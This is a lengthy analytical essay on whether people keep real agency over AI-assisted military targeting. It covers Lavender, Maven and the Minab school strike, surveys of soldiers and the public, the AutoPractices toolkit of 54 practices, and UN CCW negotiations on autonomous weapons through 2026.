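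The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It said its tools help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) also reported the military's position that the computer's data are only advisory. Nover notes that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

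Both sides could be describing the same office. If regulations say that an analyst identifies the militant and the software only assists, the denial is formally correct, even if analysts accept nearly every name after a glance and so leave the identification to the software in practice. The dispute is therefore about what officers actually looked at, which neither a policy statement nor the program's existence can show.

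Six people with first-hand experience are a serious source, and their accounts are specific enough for someone with the records to check. But they are anonymous, one journalist selected and reported their accounts, and they describe mainly the first weeks of the war. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated the story without adding witnesses. The *Guardian* published its own report, but based it on accounts that +972 had shared.

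People, not software, made the decisions that led to much of the alleged harm. Dawn reports the officers' claim that the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. In 100 such strikes, a 10 per cent error rate would mean ten wrongly chosen targets, while the rule would permit 1,500 to 2,000 bystander deaths. The second figure is an upper limit, but it suggests that the rule on bystanders could matter far more than Lavender's accuracy.

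Other software contributed to the same strikes. The Conversation describes a system called Where's Daddy? that alerted the military when a man marked as a target returned home, often to his family. According to IMEMC, a Palestinian news service, automated estimates of how many civilians were in each house were inaccurate, and sometimes officers did not know the target was absent because they had not checked in real time. A commander who relied on all three programs might be wrong about the target's identity, his location and the number of civilians at risk in the same strike.

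+972 returned to the subject later in April 2024 with *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024), in which specialists in law and AI pointed to Israel's senior commanders and to technology companies. Their view fits the officers' account better than the idea that a machine was in charge, because someone had to approve the use of the lists, drop the requirement to check them and set the number of permitted deaths.

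### Maven's speed and accuracy

The best-known figure for Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as it used the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSIS quotes the study as finding that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it measures output but not how many of the nominated targets were wrong. Counting the cell's staff also leaves out the people who build the models and prepare their training data. Bode and Nadibaidze point out in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework* that these people's work has become "invisible" by the time anyone uses the system.

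Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the system's eventual goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. An officer quoted by C4ISRNET said that a single pass through the process already took less than a minute. According to CSIS, an unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold increase.

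Published accuracy figures are older and less favourable. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021, an experimental Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

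CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, which is plausible given how fast computer vision and language models have developed, but it gives no newer accuracy rate. The old figures also measure how accurately Maven recognizes objects in images, not how often a staff using it approves the wrong target. The two rates could differ because analysts may correct many labels, and a correctly labelled building may have civilians in it.

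On 9 March 2026, before better figures were available, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, but this relies on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In April, CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) discussed the speed of the change. The Army has begun adding Maven to its courses, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, so some users had the software in operations before their schools taught it.

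### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 175 or more, according to Human Rights Watch. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had struck the school directly, along with 12 structures in the adjacent Revolutionary Guard compound. The missiles evidently hit what their users had aimed at, so the error was in choosing the target.

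The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies mainly on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of the compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. By 2019 an American analyst had noticed changes and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the database used for targeting.

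The site was therefore recorded in Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had previously taken hours to prepare such lists, and Maven did much of that work in minutes. Reviewers then examined the target in the usual stages. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, a New Indian Express summary of the same investigation, reports that their confidence in the classification stayed high throughout. The later reviewers evidently had no new information that could have lowered their confidence.

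The officials said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, in which case some of the staff thought Maven was checking the intelligence, while Palantir thought the government was. Missing a problem because the software raised no alert is a well-known form of automation bias, and the 1998 study of pilots found it even among experienced ones.

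A civilian-harm team might have provided another check, but nobody from Central Command's team reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most such units, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. The reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials did not know whether one would have caught the error.

Albergotti (2026) defends the software in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officials told him that the compound was probably on a list people had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. People would also have reviewed the target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. An internet search would have shown the school, and software that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the walls.

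This rebuts the simplest charge, that an algorithm mistook a school for a base, but is consistent with the later finding that Maven helped to move the site up the list. The software appears to have processed a record that already contained a human error, and to have done so quickly. A staff without the software would have had the same wrong record and could have made the same mistake. But if CSIS is right that preparing 1,000 targets for one day was ten times what was possible before, that staff would have had to leave most of them out or take longer.

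The figure of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours works out to about one strike every 86 seconds, but the reviews took place over several days. Nobody has published how long any reviewer spent on Minab.

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to consider the Minab strike a war crime. It found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. This is the only published finding of an official inquiry among the sources on Minab. It concerns the legal duty of precaution, which applies to an attacker regardless of the software it uses, so it does not establish what part, if any, Maven played in the error.

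The Pentagon's report would be stronger evidence on that point. Its investigators had nearly finished months earlier, but by mid-October 2026 officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Until it is released, the account of over-reliance on AI comes only from people who have read or helped write the report, which nobody else can check.

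### Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine in 2026 comes mainly from companies, and it concerns drones more than headquarters software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He said an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the publication said the same.

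The makers are not a reliable source on what units do under jamming, and their claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports of drones that finished an attack alone, unless "command" includes marking a target beforehand. Matviyuk wants to use "the human element less and less". He seems to be cautious for now partly because the software copes badly with camouflage, so his caution may not last if the software improves.

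### What the users could understand, decide and change

Applying the three parts of human agency to particular people gives uneven results, because the sources cover some parts and are silent on others.

| User | Could they understand? | Could they decide in time? | Could they change the outcome? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers reviewing Gospel's buildings | Not known | Not known | Not known | One unnamed former officer on the system's output |
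| Officers reviewing Lavender's names | Poorly, if they skipped the raw intelligence | No, at 20 seconds a name | Formally yes; effect of a refusal not known | Six unnamed officers, whom the military contradicts |
| The analyst who saw changes at Minab by 2019 | Yes, about the site | Yes | No, because the remarks never reached the main database | Unnamed officials |
| Reviewers of the Minab target in 2026 | No; the record was wrong, and some misjudged what Maven checked | Not known | Probably yes, had they known it was a school | Unnamed current and former officials |
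| Ukrainian drone operators | Not known | Not known | Yes, by the makers' account | Company statements |

The two rows on Minab matter most. The reviewers who could have removed the site did not understand what it was, and the analyst who did understand had no effect on its use. Each had part of what agency requires, and another approver with the same file would not have had both parts. Bode's proposals to diplomats included channels for raising concerns with a system's users and a chance for those users to check its output against other sources. Either might have worked here, because the contrary evidence had existed for seven years.

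Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has stressed that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Nothing in the reports contradicts him. The reviewers at Minab were exercising that authority when they approved a school as a target.

### The case for the software, and how to test it

The best argument for decision support is that staffs also work badly without it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSET researchers quoted in Army Times called the manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

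If 20 people work ten hours each on 100 targets, each target gets two hours of staff time, but at Cukor's ratio only 3.6 minutes of that is analysis. If software did all of the collecting, the same people could take on 1,000 targets and still analyse each one for 12 minutes. So a tenfold rise in pace need not mean a shallower check. But if the headquarters then cut its staff below six, each target would get less than the original 3.6 minutes of analysis.

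Cukor's percentages are a recollection from someone who built the system. Time spent collecting data is also not always wasted, because an analyst who has to fetch the old and new photographs may notice a playground. A more accurate staff may still kill more civilians if it handles more targets. A staff that gets 4 per cent of 100 targets wrong makes four mistakes, while one that gets 1 per cent of 1,000 wrong makes ten.

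Armies could test the claim that software improves targeting. An evaluator could give two teams the same 200 old target files, including ten for sites that have since become schools, clinics or homes. Both teams would have the same number of hours, but only one would have the software. The evaluator would count how many of the ten sites each team found and how many valid targets each rejected, then repeat the test with 1,000 files in the same time. The first round would measure the effect of the software and the second the effect of the faster pace. These effects cannot be separated using the reports on Minab.

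The Pentagon could also compare every target from 28 February with satellite images from the week before. One outdated site among 1,000 targets would be a much better record than thirty, but judging the software would require a similar count from a campaign without it. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. One person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. The function's value depends on how many outdated sites it misses and whether reviewers keep checking targets themselves once they know it is there.

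The useful evidence on Lavender would be the system's own logs, which could show how long each officer kept a name on the screen, whether anyone opened the raw intelligence and how many names the officers rejected. If the logs showed long reviews and frequent rejections, the military's account would be much more credible.

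## What soldiers, developers and the public say, and the practices they propose

Armies rarely publish records of how their staff use targeting software, but researchers can ask people what they would accept and what they would change. Surveys also reach people who will never appear in an accident inquiry. But respondents don't have to act on their answers, and a soldier who says she would question the software may not do so when she is tired and has a queue of targets to review.

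### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on a January 2026 online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much people left to the machine.

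| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Recommending safe evacuation routes during combat | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying potential targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options from real-time data during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

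Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country, but people otherwise distinguished little between the uses. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less supportive mainly of the fully autonomous lethal system. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a strategic necessity.

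The survey shows that people object to removing the human from lethal decisions, but it doesn't show what they want the human to do. The question about attack options mentions no person, and the label "human in the loop" is the researchers' own. That label would fit an officer with 20 seconds per target as well as one with an hour and a full file. The question about supply routes counts as non-lethal, although an army may look for a supply route to bomb it.

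None of the six descriptions mentions the system's accuracy or the expected harm to civilians, so the survey can't show whether people would accept an autonomous weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Jungherr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Horowitz and Maxey in which some opponents objected on moral grounds, while others' views depended on how well the weapon worked. The nine countries surveyed don't include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many people have much closer experience of these systems.

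### What soldiers say about trust

The West Point cadets who took the aircraft test in May 2025 also answered questions about AI in general. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree. Net agreement that AI has many beneficial applications was 88 among the cadets and 73 among the comparable members of the public. Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans was -7 among the cadets and 27 among the public. The cadets were also more worried about AI's dangers but much less likely to call it sinister.

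The cadets and the public scored almost the same on a general index of trust in AI from 0 to 1, at 0.61 and 0.59. Yet in the aircraft test the cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. Measuring only general trust would have missed this difference. Answers to the statement about accuracy match the behaviour better, but with only two groups, surveyed three years apart, the match could be a coincidence. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 their course director emailed.

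Asking about particular systems is more informative than asking about AI in general. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges this way in October 2023. He explains in Brookings' *Trust but Verify* that he varied nine attributes of imaginary military technologies, covering how soldiers would use them, with what results and under what oversight. He combined the attributes at random so that he could estimate how much each affected trust. Earlier surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers had mostly described attitudes without testing what changed them.

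In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, each judging nine scenarios. The more than 800 resulting judgements still reflect the views of fewer than a hundred people, and Lushenko himself warns against sweeping generalisations. Trust depended on the level of command at which the AI would be used and on the type of oversight. Officers could also support adopting a technology they did not trust, perhaps because they expected an enemy to adopt it. A general should therefore not assume that officers who support a new system will rely on it.

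A newer study, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to follow military AI, "especially in scenarios involving high collateral damage". People were less averse and considered the software's recommendations more thoughtfully when it gave explanations.

This seems to conflict with the drone experiment in which most participants gave way to a robot, but those participants had to identify a symbol from memory. A warning of many civilian deaths, by contrast, gives people a reason to refuse a strike, whoever recommends it. To separate distrust of the machine from concern for civilians, researchers have to compare how people respond to the same recommendation from a machine and from a human adviser. Reducing aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations people then accept are good.

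### From open questions to 54 practices

In the AutoPractices Project, which ran from June 2024 to December 2025, Bode's team asked 49 specialists what people should do at each stage of a system's life to protect human agency. The participants included lawyers, engineers, ethicists, campaigners, and serving and former soldiers. In most surveys, by contrast, people rate arrangements that someone else has designed.

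Between October 2024 and March 2025 the team circulated a questionnaire with eight open questions. Among other things, the team asked participants to name up to three activities that harm human agency and to say what training was essential. Some participants gave interviews, and 21 attended a workshop, either online or in Odense, Denmark.

*Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) presents the intermediate result, the Map of Practices. The team started with nine themes that it expected from the literature and ended up sorting the answers into eight. The theme of feedback between users and developers owes more to the participants, because it was not on the first list, which did include training and testing. The 21 people who attended the workshops discussed a draft of the map there and later commented on a draft of the toolkit, which was published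 in January 2026 with 54 practices.

Workshop participants also worked through a scenario about a swarm of uncrewed underwater vehicles. In one part, an operator recognises a harmless object that the swarm cannot identify. The operator can either tell the swarm immediately to ignore such objects in future, or only log the object and leave testers to approve any change to the swarm's software. The first option gives the operator more influence, but it changes the swarm's error rate during the mission, so the earlier test results no longer apply and everyone can end up understanding the system less well. The second keeps the test results valid but may leave the operator answering the same query repeatedly.

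The toolkit collects informed proposals, but its method cannot show that they work. The team chose whom to invite, and people who thought the subject unimportant had little reason to accept. The more than thirty participants who agreed to be named include Hepworth and Wood, whose accounts of control differ, but many in the group write about military AI professionally. The team did not publish how many participants belonged to each profession, so readers cannot tell how many had operated a weapon.

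In the questionnaire, the team also defined human agency and asked participants how to ensure it, but did not require them to say whether more agency would be worth a slower defence or a missed target. The team reports a consensus, but its analysis does not show how many participants favoured each practice. The team wrote and revised the toolkit during the project's "implementation" phase, from July to December 2025, and no phase of the project included a trial in a military unit.

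For each practice, the team noted which of the three parts of human agency it supports. The table counts these notes by stage.

| Stage | Practices | Understanding | Deliberation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 11 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Research and development | 7 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Procurement | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Testing | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Education and training | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
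| Political and strategic considerations | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Command and tactical use | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Review, reuse or retirement | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Across all stages | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 54 | 42 | 41 | 27 |

Only half the practices help people to change what happens. According to the team's notes, none of the seven training-stage practices does, although a course could teach analysts how to get a target suspended and whom to call. An army that started with the practices on understanding could produce more people like the analyst at Minab, who understood the site but had no effect on the target list.

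### Limits, design and purchase

Most of the participants' answers concerned the early stages. They wanted leaders to decide, before anyone writes software, what a system is for, where and for how long people may use it, and against which types of target. This mainly protects users' understanding of the system, because they can better predict how it will behave in conditions its designers prepared for. These decisions take planners and lawyers some time, but the larger drawback is that an army gives up some uses of the system. A commander who wanted to use it in the next province would have to wait for someone to assess it there.

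The Tornado shootdown provides some evidence for this practice beyond opinion. If the system's criteria for identifying missiles had been narrowed for that campaign, it might not have fired on the jet, but it could also have failed to recognize an unexpected weapon.

Participants wanted engineers to record the limits of the training data during development and make sure later users read the record. They also wanted screens to offer several courses of action and show which data made something a target. These practices help users understand and deliberate. In the underwater scenario, rigorous documentation slows development significantly, but this delay is an assumption of the scenario and was not measured.

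The research on automation bias supports designs that get people to verify an output, so it supports showing them the data behind a target. It gives less support to offering several options, since all of them may be attacks. A planner offered three missiles instead of one has more choice, but still isn't prompted to consider leaving the building alone.

At the procurement stage, the AutoPractices Project warns buyers not to let a supplier's priorities replace their own. One participant proposed contracts that would let users demand free modifications if "concept drift" weakened their control. This happens when conditions change so much that what the software learned no longer applies. The clause would protect users' power to act, but suppliers would probably charge more upfront, and a small army buying a finished product might not get it. The dispute between Palantir and American officials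 over who should have caught the outdated record at Minab is a good reason for contracts to at least state who checks the data.

### Testing and training

Participants wanted a system's future users to take part in testing it. Testers should check whether users understand the screen and can still make a lawful decision when the output is ambiguous. Independent auditors should repeat the tests rather than rely on results from the supplier or even an ally. The team links independent testing to all three parts of agency. It is also among the most burdensome practices, because it duplicates work and delays delivery.

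The experimental US Air Force program was far less accurate than its stated confidence implied, so a buyer should not accept a system's own estimate of its accuracy. But tests protect people only if someone acts on the results. Exercises had exposed the problems with the Patriot's identification equipment for years before the Tornado was lost. The toolkit therefore includes the option of not deploying a system that fails its tests. For that option to mean much, the testers would need a veto that an impatient commander could not easily override.

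The proposed training covers the technology, the law and people's own habits, including automation bias. Participants wanted practice with unusual cases and failures, repeated whenever the software changes. They wanted politicians and senior officers to attend as well as operators. This training helps people understand a system and question its output.

If Maven has about 80,000 users, as CSIS estimates, a four-hour course for all of them would take 320,000 hours, about as many as 160 people work in a year. A major update could make much of the course outdated.

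The evidence for training is only suggestive. The West Point comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection. The Patriot crews' lost skills suggest that neglecting training does harm, but they are weaker evidence that any particular course prevents it. Still, an army could test a course by choosing at random who takes it first. Most of the other practices would be harder to test this way.

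### Checking and contesting an output

Participants wanted users to check a system's output against other sources during operations, slow the pace when necessary, and have more than one person review a target. One participant called the slower pace "tactical patience". Cross-checking mainly protects users' ability to deliberate, while being able to pause or override a system also protects their ability to act.

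If checking a target against separate sources takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for a staff of 20. An army could do this if it had a day to prepare, but not if it wanted 1,000 decisions an hour. The participants allowed for cases in which there is no time to check, and Nadibaidze quotes one who would exempt "absolutely time critical" situations, such as defence against a fast incoming threat. That exception fits a ship under missile attack better than a strike on a building, which leaves more time for checks because the target stays where it is.

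The second source has to be independent. If an analyst checks Maven against a report copied from the same database, their agreement does not confirm the target. At Minab, a recent satellite image would have been a useful check because it did not depend on the old record. The case shows that cross-checking can work in principle, but not how many errors a staff would catch by checking every target this way.

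Users also need a channel for reporting the problems they find. Bode told diplomats in June 2026 that such channels should connect users with people at earlier stages, and that they depend on an organisation being open to feedback. The Map of Practices likewise calls for a culture in which people can report mistakes freely, though this may be difficult in a headquarters working to a deadline.

A channel for objections protects users' ability to act only if an objection has consequences. An army could, for example, suspend a contested target until a second officer gives written reasons for restoring it. If users objected to 5 per cent of 1,000 nominations and each objection took half an hour to handle, handling them all would take 25 hours. Some of the suspended targets would be valid, and an enemy unit might escape in the meantime. The Minab case supports having such a channel, but one case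 cannot show whether people would use it well. To find out, an army would need to count how many objections it received and how many were justified.

### Records, review and retirement

The other practice Bode proposed to the diplomats was keeping consistent records that pass knowledge, concerns and risks along the chain of command. The toolkit's version includes logs of the targeting process and an equivalent of an airliner's black box, which could record what users saw as well as technical faults. The team links both to understanding because they help other people learn how a system behaves. The officer who has to fill in the records gets little benefit from them in the short term.

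More detailed logs may also discourage the honesty they depend on, because an analyst who knows that a superior will read every hesitation may stop recording doubts. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who took part, warned against extensive surveillance and preferred "the security of a team built of trust and excellent communication". Armies could reduce this problem by using routine logs for learning and opening them for discipline only after a serious incident, but they would then find it harder to discover misconduct early.

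The AutoPractices Project acknowledges that documentation does not reduce risk by itself. At Minab, a longer report in the same unconnected system would not have helped. It would be more useful to require a named person to receive a warning about a target and either change the entry or explain why not. Documentation would then protect people's ability to act as well as help them understand.

Participants wanted a panel of soldiers, lawyers, engineers and others to review a system after it had been in use and compare its results with the risks that leaders had accepted. The panel could recommend keeping the system, changing it, pausing it or withdrawing it. Past reviews have had mixed effects. The US Navy redesigned its screens after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, but the Army left its training mostly unchanged after the Patriot shootdowns.

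Frequent updates make review harder. If a retest takes two weeks and the supplier changes the software every week, a unit must use either an old version or an untested one. The toolkit calls for retests only after selected types of update, which is more practical than retesting after every update, but someone must decide which updates qualify. A lower threshold for nominating buildings as targets needs a retest, while a new button colour may not.

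Withdrawing a system is hardest in the middle of a war, when a unit may have nothing to replace it and staff may have forgotten how to work without it. Before development, leaders could set an error rate at which the unit must stop using the system, so that a commander would not have to argue for withdrawal during a campaign. They could also have staff practise working without the system.

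## What states have written down, from 2012 to November 2026

An army can choose to adopt practices such as independent testing or a channel for objections, or its government can require them through national policy or a treaty. Official texts on autonomous weapons show how much governments will commit to in public. They are weaker evidence of what armed forces do, because a government may agree to wording that its weapons already satisfy or that it plans to interpret loosely.

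### Formulas from 2012 to 2022

The Pentagon's 2012 directive requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 edition kept that phrase. Designers must meet the requirement years before an attack, and it sets no fixed level of judgment. American officials told the UN talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can therefore exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to release the weapon.

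The directive's more detailed requirements address human agency more directly. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period its commander intended and, since 2023, within the intended area. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. These rules support understanding and action, but they do not guarantee anyone time to deliberate.

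In 2019 the CCW's parties adopted eleven guiding principles. One of them, which Article 36 (2019) reproduces, begins "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Another, on human-machine interaction, was new that year, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. It allows people to interact with a weapon in various ways and at various stages of its life, as long as the weapon's use complies with the law. Under this principle, states should consider the operational context and the weapon's characteristics when they determine the "quality and extent" of the interaction.

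By 2019, states had thus accepted that the quality of the human role matters, but they had not defined what makes it good. Article 36 thought the new principle useful only as a placeholder. It pointed out that "operational context" could mean the circumstances of one operation or something as broad as use at sea. If the term is read broadly, a navy could give humans the same role in an empty ocean as in a crowded strait.

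The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a more specific position in May 2021, recommending that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and the use of any autonomous weapon against people. For other autonomous weapons, it wanted limits set before release on targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use. It also wanted humans to supervise the weapon effectively after release and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

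In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Unlike the ICRC's position, the British policy accepts either real-time supervision of the weapon or operating limits set beforehand. In October 2022 the United States joined 69 other states in a statement on the need for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits* reported.

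"Appropriate" is a reasonable word for a rule that has to cover both a ship's gun and a weapon that searches for hours, since any fixed amount of human involvement would be wrong for one of them. But the government that uses the weapon also decides what is appropriate, so a breach is very hard to prove. A breach would be easier to prove against a list of concrete measures.

### The draft of December 2025

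CCW decisions need consensus, so any party can block one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) from 2024 to 2026, kept revising a single "rolling text" to find wording that nobody would block. The text built on earlier results, including the group's 2023 report, which had already covered limits on targets, duration and area, as well as training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

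The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target. States may not use such a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as IHL requires. The text then states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for compliance with the law, and lists measures that states should take:

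- A human assesses the legal obligations, under a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethics.
- The people responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
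- The weapon operates inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The limit on the number of attacks, unlike the other limits, can keep a mistake from being repeated many times. Suppose a commander releases twenty small munitions over 10 square kilometres for two hours to attack armoured vehicles. If the software mistakes a local type of tractor for an armoured vehicle, it could hit twenty tractors without leaving the area, exceeding the time or attacking a forbidden type of target. If the munitions needed new permission after every three attacks, the commander would have a chance to inspect the first three wrecks and call off the rest.

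Because the measure on deactivation is worded with "and/or", a timer that shuts the weapon down after two hours would satisfy it, even if no person could stop the weapon before then.

The draft also says that states should test the weapon in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators in its capabilities and limits, and give them understandable interfaces. States should also take steps against automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft does not name any. A state could therefore show its crews a ten-minute video about automation bias and claim to have taken such steps. A useful rule would require the state to measure how many planted errors its crews catch.

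The draft's wording is firmest where it repeats existing law. Using an inherently indiscriminate weapon is "prohibited", whereas states "should" provide training, interfaces and measures against automation bias. According to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, observers at a consultation in January 2026 argued that legal reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. They also objected to a clause that lets states keep a few unlawful weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The clause came from the treaty on cluster munitions, but one participant pointed out that In den Bosch had left out that treaty's reporting duties.

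He had also moved human judgement and control out of the part of the draft on existing IHL and into the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made the idea easier to accept for states that deny it is already law, but it also let them argue that they are not bound by it until they agree to a new instrument.

### American objections and the suppliers' limits

The United States had objected to the concept of context-appropriate human judgment and control in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that the term was new, that IHL did not require such judgment and control, and that states disagreed about what it meant. It wanted the group to spell out the existing legal duties and the measures that help fulfil them.

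At the session of 2 to 6 March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations thought this too weak. A commander can act carefully and in good faith and still be unable to limit what a weapon does, so the American phrase describes how she acts but not whether she can limit the weapon's effects. The proposal was also narrower than the 2022 joint statement, in which the United States had accepted the word "control".

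A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had quarrelled with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over the same issue. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth had issued a strategy for adopting AI faster, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Anthropic's terms forbade using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to change these terms, but it refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

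Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract wording, which Varella describes as alleged, bars the use of OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much this excludes depends on whether any law, regulation or policy does require human control. The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgment, and American diplomats refused the term "human control" at the March session in Geneva. Read strictly, the clause could exclude almost nothing, unless the directive's requirement of human judgment is treated as a requirement of human control.

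Supplier terms can take effect much faster than a treaty. But they apply only to one customer's use of one product, and the customer can buy from a competitor.

### Why "control" moved ahead of "human judgment"

At the group's final meeting, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, a new paragraph proposed by in den Bosch changed the order of the words to "control and human judgment". It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects of an attack that it would comply with IHL. The transcript of the debate (United Nations, 2026) was produced by automatic speech recognition, so it shows the delegates' positions more clearly than their exact words.

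Israel supported the change because "human judgment and control", read as one concept, implied that a person had to control the weapon continuously while it was running. In its view, people can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain's reason was that "human control" leaves out some of the ways armed forces control their weapons, which include technical limits and systems of governance as well as human decisions. Britain said that a human has to make the legal judgment, and that "measures of control" then put that judgment into effect.

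Canada and Panama both preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Canada could accept it only if the paragraph still had people determining how much control an attack needed. Panama wanted Ireland's addition to the paragraph and argued that human control was necessary to establish who would be legally responsible if a weapon's use led to a war crime.

In reply to the British point, Pakistan said that every measure of control is human, because people draw the boundary, set the time limit and choose the types of target. It added that if "control" stands alone, readers may conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise recommended attaching "human" to both words.

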